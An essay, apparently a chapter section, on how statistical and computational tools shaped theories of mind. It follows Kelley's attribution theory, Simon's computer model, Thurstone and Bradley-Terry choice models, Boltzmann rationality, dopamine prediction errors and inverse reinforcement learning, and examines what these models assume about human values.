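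### Causes as an analysis of variance

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people work out causes in much the same way as psychologists do. By then, about 70% of experimental articles in psychology used analysis of variance, which the statistician Ronald Fisher had developed by the 1920s. This method divides the variation in results into a part associated with each possible cause and a remainder. If a cause's part is large compared with the remainder, the researcher concludes that the cause made a difference.

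Suppose Maria cries at a film. If nine in ten viewers cry at it and Maria rarely cries at others, her crying varies with the film, so an observer who reasons as Kelley proposed will conclude that the film caused it. If hardly anyone else cries and Maria cries at most films, the observer will conclude that something about Maria caused it. People do sometimes reason like this, for example when they get a rash after each of three prawn meals and stop eating prawns.

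Kelley's theory spread quickly, drawing more than 900 references in a decade, and it changed what psychologists studied. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte had shown people moving dots. When one dot reached another and the second moved off, people saw the first one launch it. Michotte thought they perceived the cause without inferring it, and they needed to see it only once. An analysis of variance needs repeated observations, so researchers who followed Kelley told people how often things happened. Frequencies had played no part in the work of Michotte or of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children think.

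Piaget had distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking, and Michotte's work still reflected Aristotle's four kinds of cause, which include a thing's purpose. Kelley's theory kept only one kind. In 1991 Gigerenzer compared it to Aristotle's material cause, what a thing is made of, but Gigerenzer and Sturm compare it to the efficient cause, what sets off a change, which makes more sense.

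Leaving out purposes matters greatly for anyone who wants to infer values. Suppose a man who has never missed work takes an afternoon off to sit with a dying friend. He has done this only once, so there are no frequencies to compare. Even if he did it every week, the frequencies would show that his absences coincided with his friend's illness, but not that he went for his friend's sake.

Kelley's theory reflects both the tool's mathematics and how psychologists used it. They used significance tests to reject hypotheses and took their data for granted. Early nineteenth-century astronomers used similar tests to throw out suspicious observations while trusting their theory. Gigerenzer suggests that if Kelley had been one of those astronomers, he would have described people as doubting what they see when it conflicts with what they expect. People seem to do that too, particularly when someone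 they love behaves badly.

### Theories that came before their tools

If psychologists accept a theory because they know the tool it is based on, we would expect them to reject a theory proposed before they know the tool. Gigerenzer found one psychologist who compared the mind to a statistician too early, and another who had the right mathematics but never made the comparison.

In the 1940s, Egon Brunswik, at Berkeley, began to describe perception as the work of "an intuitive statistician". This statistician calculated correlations, as Brunswik himself did. Experimental psychologists regarded correlation as the method of a rival branch of psychology, and they generally misunderstood or rejected Brunswik's idea. One of them, Ernest Hilgard, wrote in 1955 that "Correlation is an instrument of the devil". Interest in Brunswik's models grew only in the mid-1960s, after his death.

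Louis Thurstone published a model of perceptual judgment in 1927 that was formally equivalent to signal detection theory, with the same two overlapping bell curves. But his model didn't treat the mind as a statistician who weighs the consequences of mistakes and sets a cutoff. The same formula can therefore express quite different pictures of the mind. In models like Thurstone's, randomness stands for whatever the experimenter doesn't know or control, whereas in signal detection theory it stands for what the person doesn't know.

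Both examples fit the heuristic, but Gigerenzer knew of only one case of each kind. Brunswik was also working across a bitter divide between two groups of psychologists, and that alone might have made his idea fail, whatever his colleagues knew about statistics. The history of the computer offers more evidence.

### Simon learns to program

In the summer of 1954, Herbert Simon, known for studying how organisations make decisions, learned to program the IBM 701, IBM's first computer to store its own programs. Later that summer he began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. *Mind as Computer* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) presents this as a second case of a tool that became a theory of mind.

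Simon's view of the computer as more than a calculator mattered because few psychologists of the time thought that arithmetic was a good model of thinking. His collaborator Allen Newell had never used a computer for arithmetic. At the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, Newell had first used a punched-card calculator to print symbols that stood for the aircraft shown on a radar screen. Symbols can also stand for chess pieces or steps in an argument.

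Their first program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in symbolic logic by trial and error, guided by rules of thumb. For example, it compared the current expression with the one it had to prove and chose a step that would reduce the difference. Before it ran on a machine, Simon's wife, children and some graduate students acted it out. Newell wrote each part of the program on a card, and each person followed one card when called on. The finished program found one proof more elegant than the published version, and Newell and Simon named it co-author of a paper, which a logic journal rejected.

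When a program proves theorems, we know that its steps are enough to prove them, but not that people take the same steps. Newell and Simon addressed this problem well by asking people to think aloud while solving problems and comparing what they said with the program's intermediate steps.

Chess later showed why that comparison was necessary. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and he expected it to use strategies taken from human experts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it chose its moves in a very different way from a grandmaster. It could assess about 200 million moves a second, while Kasparov said he thought only four or five moves ahead.

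Simon also assumed that the mind shared some features of the computers he knew. Those machines did one thing at a time, and he later recalled that "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". He and a colleague built this assumption into EPAM, a program meant to simulate how people memorise things, so that the amount it learned would be roughly proportional to the time it spent. The assumption was reasonable and testable, but it came from how computers worked, and when computers that did many things at once became available, psychologists began to model the mind on those instead.

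Some features of computational theories of mind came from programmers' habits. Programmers divide long programs into subroutines, and textbooks advise them to hide each subroutine's inner workings from the rest. This makes no difference to the computer, but it makes programs easier for people to read and correct. In 1989 the psychologist Willem Levelt published a model of speech whose parts were sealed off from one another in this way, and Gigerenzer and Sturm report that critics attacked that assumption. Nobody has to read or correct the mental process that produces a sentence, so the programmers' reason for the rule doesn't apply to it.

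### Why psychologists waited

In 1957 Simon also predicted that within ten years most psychological theories would be computer programs or statements about computer programs. Most psychologists ignored him, including some who had good reason to be interested.

As late as 1969, nobody at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had used its computer to simulate thinking, even though George Miller, a co-founder, championed the new computational approach. For *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein searched the centre's annual reports from the 1960s and found few papers or meetings about computer simulation. Getting a program to work could take months. The subtitle of a 1966 technical report, *Programmanship*, offered to help readers get the better of a computer without tearing its wires out. In 1965–66 the computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, but debugging and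 maintenance took up 56 of them, leaving 27 for everything else.

Simon had trouble winning support even in his own department, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. From about 1961, he and two colleagues had federal money for computer simulation and tried to recruit the younger psychologists. Most "did not become believers", he wrote, and stayed as close as they dared to behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour without referring to the mind.

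The theory spread along with computers. In 1967, 15% of the cognitive research grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health included money for computing, and by 1975, 46% did. At a symposium Carnegie Mellon held in 1973, every paper by its own researchers mentioned some kind of computer simulation. In 1979 Simon estimated that the number of researchers working on information processing had probably doubled or tripled in about six years. Gigerenzer and Goldstein take him to mean researchers at Carnegie Mellon, while Gigerenzer and Sturm take him to mean psychologists in general, so it isn't clear how widespread the growth was.

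Gigerenzer and Goldstein give much of the credit to personal computers, which reached laboratories in the late 1970s. These computers probably helped, but they came too late to explain the change at Carnegie Mellon or the rise in grants.

Another, simpler explanation for the delay is that psychologists without a working computer couldn't run simulations, however convincing they found the theory. Simon named two obstacles, that psychologists didn't know computers and that most campuses had no suitable machines or software. Only the first supports the claim that using a tool makes people readier to believe a theory based on it. The Harvard figures are evidence of both obstacles.

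Hilary Putnam began comparing mental states with the states of a computing machine in 1960. His papers soon became influential among philosophers, who didn't need computers for their work, while psychologists stayed reluctant or unaware. Gigerenzer and Sturm take this as a sign that psychologists needed to be familiar with computers before they would accept the idea. But the philosophers' response also shows that a whole discipline could take the idea seriously without using computers every day.

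### Simon's replies

Simon read a draft of Gigerenzer and Goldstein's account and responded in letters and emails. He liked the general argument ("right on!") and found their explanation of the slow acceptance convincing, but he had two serious objections.

Simon rejected the word "metaphor" in the subtitle *Birth of a Metaphor*. He thought a program that simulates human thought was a psychological theory, just as much as a system of equations is a theory in physics. The comparison is a good one because both specify how one state of a system, such as the planets or a problem-solver, leads to the next, so both can turn out to be wrong. He had held this view for decades. When the mathematician Richard Bellman complained in 1958 about loose talk of machines that think, learn and create, Simon and Newell replied that they meant by these words "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior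 of humans".

Simon was right that a program can be a theory. The Logic Theorist implied definite claims about thinking, which could be tested against what people said while thinking aloud. But not every comparison with computers is a theory. The statement that people "store" and "retrieve" memories can't be tested this way without an account of how they do it.

He also disputed the order of events. He agreed that the computer was "the crucial new thing" behind the change in psychology, but thought that only people who had already wondered how to describe humans as information processors could have seen it this way. He and his colleagues had been studying decisions in organisations and at an experimental air-defence station, and without that work, he wrote, "we would have been just as blind as the engineers and mathematicians". The idea suggested a use for the tool, which then "made the idea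 tangible and implementable". He warned against replacing one single cause with another.

There is good evidence for his version. Years before he used a computer, Simon had studied how officials in Milwaukee's recreation department set their budgets. He concluded that it "was hopeless" to describe them as maximising utility, because they mostly took last year's budget and made small changes. This led to his theory of bounded rationality, in which people with limited time and knowledge settle for an option that is good enough. The rules of thumb in the Logic Theorist came partly from that work and partly from the mathematician George Pólya, who had taught Newell. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two other founders of artificial intelligence, also had the idea of using computers to model thought, but according to Simon they based their programs on formal logic. If the theory had come from working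 with computers, all four men should have reached much the same one.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein largely accept this. They answer that asking which came first is the wrong question, because tools, data and theories influence one another in a spiral. This account is more plausible than the simple version of the heuristic but harder to test, because almost any history would fit it.

The idea of the computer came partly from the way people organised work. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of enormous mathematical tables among a hierarchy of workers, with a few mathematicians at the top and 70 or 80 unskilled people at the bottom who only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage had this system in mind when he designed machines to do the calculating. Simon unknowingly repeated Prony's method when he handed out cards to his family, and he was delighted when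 Gigerenzer and Goldstein pointed this out.

### From origin to error

Gigerenzer argues that psychologists accepted these theories partly because they used the tools. The philosopher David Papineau asked how scientists could be tracking the truth if a change in laboratory equipment had persuaded them. He thought it would be a disaster if such a change were enough by itself to get a theory accepted. If it were only necessary, psychologists may also have needed good experimental evidence to accept a theory.

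Gigerenzer and Sturm reply that a theory's origin does not show whether it is right or wrong. Gigerenzer had made the same point in 1991, adding that good ideas are hard to come by and that we should be grateful for them "whatever their lineage".

A theory's origin does affect how strongly other people's agreement supports it. Suppose that once computers were common in their laboratories, psychologists were 90% likely to accept the computer model whether or not it was true. Its popularity would then be no evidence for it, just as a visit to the near café is no evidence of what someone values if they would have gone there out of habit anyway. But discounting a theory's popularity only returns its probability to what it was before popularity was considered, and doesn't affect the experimental evidence.

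Gigerenzer and Sturm think the tools can affect the experiments too. A tool suggests a theory, the theory requires a certain kind of data, and the tool produces that data, so all three may support one another in a circle, though they don't claim this always happens. Signal detection theory seems to have avoided this, because the data it required could count against it, as Tanner's listeners showed. Kelley's theory was more at risk. If researchers give people a table of frequencies and ask for a cause, people will use the frequencies, since they have little else to go on. Such an experiment can show how people use frequencies, but not how often they find causes without them.

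Knowing where a theory came from is most useful when it suggests what to test next. In *How to Explain Behavior?*, Gigerenzer (2020) advises examining the assumptions that a tool transfers to the mind. His 1991 article gives an example from a 1973 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told one group of people that a set of personality descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. They asked both groups how likely it was that each person described was an engineer. The two groups gave about the same answers, and Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people ignore how common each profession is.

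Those proportions are relevant only if the descriptions are a random sample. Gigerenzer noticed that psychologists often ran statistical tests without checking such assumptions, and suspected that they had carried the habit over into their studies of reasoning. The experimenters had used only a single word to tell participants that the sample was random, and it wasn't. He and two colleagues repeated the experiment but had people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves. The participants' answers were then closer to what Bayes' rule requires than to what they would have been if people had ignored the proportions. An AI system designed to correct for this "bias" might therefore have overruled people who hadn't believed that the descriptions were chosen at random.

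Gigerenzer found a similar blind spot in another well-known problem. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a night-time accident was blue, and 15% of the city's cabs are blue. Bayes' rule gives a probability of (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or 0.41, that the cab was blue. People typically answered 0.80, which Tversky and Kahneman called an error. Gigerenzer objects that statisticians disagree about such cases, and that someone who starts with even odds on the two colours will get 0.80. He is right that the share of cabs in the city may differ from the share in accidents at night, but it is surely some guide, and it would be odd to ignore it. The hidden assumption that the tool's history exposes here is therefore a fairly sensible one.

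The noisy-rational model of human choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, borrows from physics that had itself borrowed from the study of people. Astronomers used the bell curve to handle errors in measuring a star's position. In the nineteenth century, Adolphe Quetelet applied it to society, treating the average person as the true value and everyone else as an error. Ludwig Boltzmann and James Clerk Maxwell then reasoned that gas molecules might be like Quetelet's people, unpredictable individually but regular in large numbers.

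The history of the computer model also suggests what it may leave out. The Logic Theorist's goal was to prove whatever theorem Newell and Simon gave it. A program of this kind can be a good theory of how people pursue a goal, but it doesn't explain why they care about it. Simon later recognized part of this gap. After reading the page proofs of a book on rules of thumb that Gigerenzer and his colleagues published in 1999, he wrote that one deficiency of current theory was that it didn't treat loyalty to groups as a major part of human motivation.

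## From measuring preference to inferring reward, 1927 to 2008

Programs like the Logic Theorist were given their goals. To infer goals, AI researchers use formulas that came mostly from psychologists, economists, statisticians and physicists. The oldest of these formulas began as a way to grade things like handwriting.

### Judges who waver

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) offered a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of a child's drawing. A judge repeatedly compares specimens two at a time and doesn't always give the same answer about the same pair. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two specimens seem to the judge. Two samples of handwriting must seem far apart if the judge prefers one of them 99% of the time, and close if the figure is 55%.

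In his account, each look at a specimen gives the judge an impression of its quality, and these impressions vary in a bell curve around a typical value. The judge picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. This leads to the law

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical impressions of the two specimens, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much those impressions vary. The correlation r accounts for impressions that rise and fall together, as when a judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens. The value x₁₂ is the percentage of the judge's choices that favor the first specimen, converted into a number of standard deviations.

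Thurstone declined to say what happens inside the judge. He let readers call the process "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical", and he called the scale "at best an artificial construct". In *The Measurement of Value*, he later described the scale's unit as "frankly subjective". His law therefore requires only that a person's impressions fluctuate. The person doesn't have to want anything, since a judge can grade handwriting without caring about it. But Thurstone soon moved on to likes and dislikes. *The Measurement Papers of Louis Leon Thurstone*, a bibliography, lists a 1928 study of nationality preferences and a 1930 scale for attitudes towards the movies.

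Applying the full law by hand to a long list of specimens took an "almost prohibitive" amount of arithmetic, so Thurstone offered simpler versions. In the simplest, the impressions of every specimen vary independently and by the same amount, and the distance between two specimens is √2 times x₁₂. He recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected one that allowed unequal variation to be more useful. He also pooled answers from many judges, which he considered safe as long as prejudices had not split the group "in some curious way".

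In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gave an example of how the simplest version, which assumes that judges' impressions of every specimen vary equally, can go wrong. Judges prefer specimen B to A 71% of the time, and C to B 71% of the time. A researcher who uses this version will conclude that the two gaps in quality are the same. But if the judges' impressions of some specimens vary more than their impressions of others, one gap can be 50% larger than the other.

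### Shoppers and gamblers

Economists, by contrast, studied choice because they wanted to explain what people buy but couldn't measure the satisfaction people get from it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that relied only on purchases, an approach economists later called revealed preference. Under this theory, a shopper who buys fish when curry is just as affordable counts as preferring fish. To be consistent, the shopper must not buy curry on another day when fish is just as affordable.

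Samuelson wanted economics to depend less on claims about what shoppers feel. A value learner uses his idea for the opposite purpose, to find out what somebody cares about. This is riskier, because predicting choices well is not enough. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 objection that choosing something is different from judging it better. For example, a guest who leaves the last slice of cake for someone else may still think the cake is delicious.

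A single choice between fish and curry doesn't indicate how strongly the shopper prefers fish. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in 1944 by considering gambles. *The Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook from 1662, had already advised readers to consider how likely a good or evil was as well as how great it was. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states that if someone's choices between gambles obey a few consistency rules, there is a utility function whose expected value those choices maximise. One rule is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

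Suppose a woman would most like to spend her week off by the sea and would least like to spend it at work. We can assign the sea a utility of 1 and work a utility of 0. If she likes a guaranteed week in the mountains exactly as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of work, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. For the theorem to apply, she only has to choose as though she had calculated these utilities. We chose 0 and 1 arbitrarily, so her 0.7 can't be compared with anyone else's.

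Von Neumann later helped design early electronic computers, but his theorem describes a consistent gambler, whom economists could have described without computers. Real people are less consistent. Lambert and colleagues point out that people's preferences change with culture and experience, for reasons that don't apply to a perfectly rational agent. They also mention the economist Albert Hirschman's view that people have preferences about their own preferences, as a smoker who wants to quit does, which makes preferences very hard to measure.

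### From taste tests to the noisy-rational model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for analysing experiments in which judges compare items in pairs, such as taste tests. Each item has a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that A wins:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and as A's lead grows, its chance of winning approaches 100%. Thurstone's simplest version gives almost the same curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published an equivalent formula in 1929 for rating chess players from tournament results, where it describes who wins games rather than what anyone prefers.

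*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the same formula as a model of how a fallible human labeller produces answers, and developers now use it to train language models. The formula limits the kinds of preference that a learner can represent. Suppose someone prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each gap in score is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2, and the formula predicts that the person will prefer A to C 88% of the time. But someone might prefer A to B for its taste, B to C for its price and C to A because it is healthier. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that methods that rely on this formula can represent only transitive preferences that fit on a single scale, which excludes cycles like this one.

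The psychologist Duncan Luce extended the formula to larger sets of options in 1959. His choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is available. Each option therefore has a positive weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options.

The economist Gérard Debreu soon found a problem with Luce's axiom. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose a Debussy recording or a recording of a Beethoven symphony. A shop then adds a second, equally good recording of the same symphony. Under the axiom, all three recordings are equally likely to be chosen, so the chance of choosing Debussy falls from a half to a third. But a second version of the Beethoven gives the person no obvious reason to want Debussy less.

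The noisy-rational model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, is a case of Luce's axiom. The weight of each option c is e raised to the power of β times its expected utility, U(c):

P(c) = e^(βU(c)) / Σ e^(βU(c′))

The sum runs over all available options. If β is 0, the person chooses completely at random, and as β increases, the person becomes more likely to take the best option. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in scores multiplied by β.

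### What a 73% preference can hide

Suppose Priya and Tom each choose soup over salad 73% of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to one. Since e is about 2.7, β times the difference in reward must be about 1 for both.

Priya chooses carefully, with a β of 4, and values soup only 0.25 more than salad. Tom pays little attention to menus, with a β of 0.25, but values soup 4 more than salad. The product is 1 in both cases, so each chooses soup about 73% of the time, and a learner who sees only their choices cannot tell Priya's weak preference from Tom's strong one. Observing ten thousand more lunches would make the estimate of that 73% more precise, but would not separate β from the difference in reward.

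If the canteen has one bowl of soup left, a system that assumes the same β for everyone will infer that Priya and Tom want it equally, though on these numbers Tom wants it 16 times as much. The system could observe how reliably each of them accepts an extra pound, then measure how much they want the soup relative to the pound. But it would have to assume that a pound is worth the same to both of them, and it can't confirm that from their choices.

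The same problem can arise within one person. Suppose Priya chooses lunch carefully but finds insurance policies baffling, and picks the better policy only 55% of the time. A learner that uses one β for all her choices will infer that the difference between the policies hardly matters to her, though it may matter more to her than any lunch. In Thurstone's case, too, equal percentages concealed unequal gaps. A wrong β preserves the ranking of one person's options only if the same β applies to all of that person's choices.

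### Reward enters the brain

The choice formulas describe one decision at a time, whereas people often do something unpleasant now for the sake of something later. In the 1950s Richard Bellman, the mathematician who complained about loose talk of thinking machines, developed a way to solve problems that involve a series of decisions. The Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

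V(s) is the value of situation s. For each action a, the equation adds the immediate reward to the average value of the situations s′ that might follow, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Suppose a student can either revise tonight (reward −1) and pass an exam tomorrow (reward 10), or watch a film tonight (reward 2) and fail (reward 0). If γ is 0.9, revising is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and watching the film is worth 2.

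According to Lambert and colleagues, engineers first used these methods to control systems, where "reward" or "cost" could mean something stable and measurable, such as energy consumption. The word "reinforcement" came from psychology and entered the mathematics in the 1960s.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe what psychologists contributed. Edward Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes by trial and error and concluded that animals repeat actions that bring pleasant results. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a cue predicted an outcome and then added a second cue. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, because the first already predicted what would happen. This suggested that animals learn when their predictions are wrong. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a formula in 1972, and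 in the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to predictions that change from moment to moment. Their method, temporal difference learning, calculates an error each time a prediction changes:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

This error is the reward just received plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction.

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued that brain cells that release dopamine signal this same error. Schultz had recorded from these cells in monkeys that learned to touch a lever when a light came on to get a drop of juice. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is also 1. Before training, the monkey expects nothing, so when the juice arrives the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the cells fire. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs when the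 light comes on. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the cells no longer respond. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1, and the cells fire below their normal rate at the moment it was due. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine cells behaved in these ways.

The match is impressive, especially the timing of the dip. This case differs from Simon's, in which a theory of thought came from the computer. Schultz and colleagues point out that data on animal learning had inspired the algorithm. Psychologists took the idea from animals, computer scientists made it into an algorithm, and neuroscientists used the algorithm to interpret the brain. Neuroscientists were slow to accept this interpretation. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Montague recalls that journals rejected an earlier paper on the monkeys seven times before it appeared in 1996. This fits Gigerenzer's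 claim that scientists resist theories based on tools they don't use, although journals reject papers for many other reasons.

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) had already used the theory to predict how people would choose in a card game. Montague, Hyman and Cohen later went much further, writing that dopamine is central to how people value money and "other human beings". One of their headings, "Reinforcement signals define an agent's goals", is too strong, even though they admitted that a full account of behaviour would need vastly more than simple models of dopamine.

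A signal that teaches an animal what to repeat can reinforce behavior that doesn't serve the animal's needs, or that a person wouldn't want on reflection. According to the 1997 paper, cocaine and amphetamine are addictive partly because they prolong dopamine's effects, and rats that can press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically often prefer it to food and sex. A learner that equated a person's values with whatever triggers dopamine would infer that an addict values the drug, even if he is desperate to quit.

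### Dopamine's challengers

Researchers have replicated the dopamine finding many times. Dudhabhate and Costa also describe a direct test in rats. Stimulating dopamine cells made the animals learn about a second cue that they would normally have ignored, as Kamin's rats ignored theirs. This is good evidence that dopamine helps cause learning.

But other results are hard to explain as errors in predicted reward. Some dopamine cells respond when an animal gets an unexpected kind of reward that is worth no more than the one it expected. Dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward, such as when an animal learns that one neutral event follows another. Dudhabhate and Costa think neuroscientists will probably either improve the theory significantly or abandon it.

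They also observe that dopamine signals mostly fit the simple theory in tasks that it can solve. The choice of experiment may therefore have made the theory look more complete than it is. Eckstein, in *Towards a general model of human reward-based learning*, notes that researchers who study how people learn from rewards often take both their tasks and their models from reinforcement learning. In a game where people repeatedly choose between slot machines, they can do little except learn about rewards. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) warns that animals' real learning rules may not match any formula researchers have thought of.

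*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that animals learn a little from each pairing of a cue and a reward. Thirsty mice were trained to expect sugar water after a tone. One group had 50 pairings in a daily session of about an hour, a minute apart, and the other had only six, ten minutes apart. If the idea were right, the first group should have learned much sooner.

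Both groups needed about the same total time. The mice with one-minute gaps took 94 pairings on average, and those with ten-minute gaps took 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many pairings in the ten-minute group. A comparison of 30-second and 300-second gaps gave a similar ratio, 176 pairings to 16.7.

Burke and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a reward prompts the animal to learn what came before it. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine in this theory signals a causal association instead of an error in prediction. Defenders of temporal difference learning could reply that their theory allows any learning rate, so they can set it ten times higher for the second group. That would fit the data, but it wouldn't explain why the rate increased in proportion to the gap. Other neuroscientists still defend temporal difference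 learning. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, from October 2025, treats dopamine as the error signal and looks for the wiring that computes it.

This dispute has limited bearing on value learning. If Schultz and colleagues are right about dopamine, their work helps explain how people learn to pursue rewards, but it does not show that everything people value fits into one reward function. People could still choose as though they had such a function even if that account of dopamine is wrong.

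### From bees to inverse reinforcement learning

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he suggested it could help build computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. Two years later, Russell and Andrew Ng developed the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They proposed using these algorithms to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find the reward function "being optimized by a natural system".

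Ng and Russell supported the second use with research on animals. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), their examples in the introduction were foraging bees and singing birds. Neuroscientists, including Montague and Dayan, had modelled bees as reinforcement learners, but these models took the reward as given. Ng and Russell objected that a bee might weigh nectar against the length of the flight and the risk from wind and predators, and that nobody could know the weights beforehand. They thought the same applied to people's economic behaviour. They concluded that researchers should treat the reward function as unknown and infer it from what the animal does.

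This is a good argument for measuring trade-offs, but the evidence about learning doesn't support Ng and Russell's assumption that behaviour is optimal. Although they drew on theories of learning to support their method, their algorithms take "observed, optimal behavior" as input, which assumes that the animal has finished learning. A bee that learns by trial and error will visit poor flowers while it finds out which are good, and an algorithm that assumes the bee's behaviour is optimal will infer that it likes the poor ones.

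Ashwood, Jha and Pillow wrote in 2022 that inverse reinforcement learning had yet to be widely used in neuroscience. The method has a second precursor, in economics. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) relates it to revealed preference, which usually concerns single choices, and explains that inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to long sequences of decisions.

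Ng and Russell also found that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If every situation has a reward of zero, for example, all flights are equally good, so any flight the bee takes is optimal. A learner needs some further principle to choose among the reward functions that fit what it has seen.

### Taxi drivers and maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) took such a principle from physics. Edwin Jaynes had argued in 1957 that when we know only a few averages, we should choose probabilities that match those averages and otherwise assume as little as possible. Entropy, the sum of −P ln P over all possibilities, is higher the less we assume. If all we know about a gas is the average energy of its molecules, maximising entropy gives the Boltzmann distribution.

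Ziebart and colleagues applied this to drivers. They described each route by a list of features f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and required the model's average features to match those of the routes the drivers took. Of all the probabilities that satisfy this requirement, those with the highest entropy have the form

P(route) = e^(θ·f) / Z

Here θ is a list of weights for how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The learner chooses the weights that make the observed routes most probable. The equation is the noisy-rational formula applied to whole routes, with β absorbed into the weights.

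The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and the model described them with 22 features. Ziebart and colleagues trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered. A simple model that assumed everyone took the fastest route matched 72.4%. The new model predicted at least 90% of the route correctly on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the simple one.

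These are real improvements, but assuming that drivers want to save time was enough to get most of the accuracy. Ziebart and colleagues also discarded about 30% of the trips for being too short, too noisy or too "cyclic". This was reasonable if they wanted to recommend routes, since a driver circling for passengers has no route to recommend, but it also removed some of the behaviour that least fits the idea of a driver heading efficiently for a destination.

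The older method gave a probability to each turn instead of each complete route. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which start down the same street. The older method splits the drivers evenly at the first junction, so the route that starts on a different street gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues objected that this makes equally good routes unequally likely, and that the percentages can change when the same routes are driven in reverse. Their method gives each of the three routes a probability of one third.

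That is an improvement if the three routes are really different, but if two of them differ only by a side street, the new method has the problem that Debreu found with the records. Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 73% of trips and a back road on the rest, and the only feature is whether a route uses the motorway. If the map has one back road, the inferred weight on the motorway is about 1. If the map lists two versions of that back road, the same driver appears to like motorways more, with a weight of about 1.7, because a driver with no preference would now take the motorway only a third of the time.

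### How much of this is computational?

The most influential assumptions about people in these formulas came from psychology and economics, not from computing. Thurstone treated inconsistency as random variation in 1927. Samuelson assumed in 1938 that shoppers have consistent preferences, and von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed in 1944 that gamblers can put everything they care about on one scale. Economists and psychologists might still describe people in these ways if nobody had ever built a computer. A critic who thinks that value learners misread people because their designers see humans as machines would have to explain why so many of these assumptions came from studies of handwriting and shopping.

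The exponential formula is also poor evidence of a computational self-image because people can justify it in very different ways. Luce derived it from an axiom about choice. Economists can derive it by assuming that people always choose what they value most at that moment and that those values vary randomly in a particular way. For Jaynes, the randomness reflected what an observer doesn't know, so a driver in Ziebart and colleagues' model might have an excellent reason for every turn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another justification, in which people must use energy to find out which option is best. Only this last one describes someone with limited resources for computation, and its mathematics comes from thermodynamics.

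Reinforcement learning has a stronger claim to be computational. Bellman's equation breaks a long plan into small steps so that a person or machine can calculate the best one. For this to work, a description of the present situation must include everything relevant from the past. Schultz and colleagues list a version of this requirement among the two main assumptions of temporal difference learning. It suits chess, where the position of the pieces contains nearly everything a player needs to know, but it suits people less well because they act on past promises and favours.

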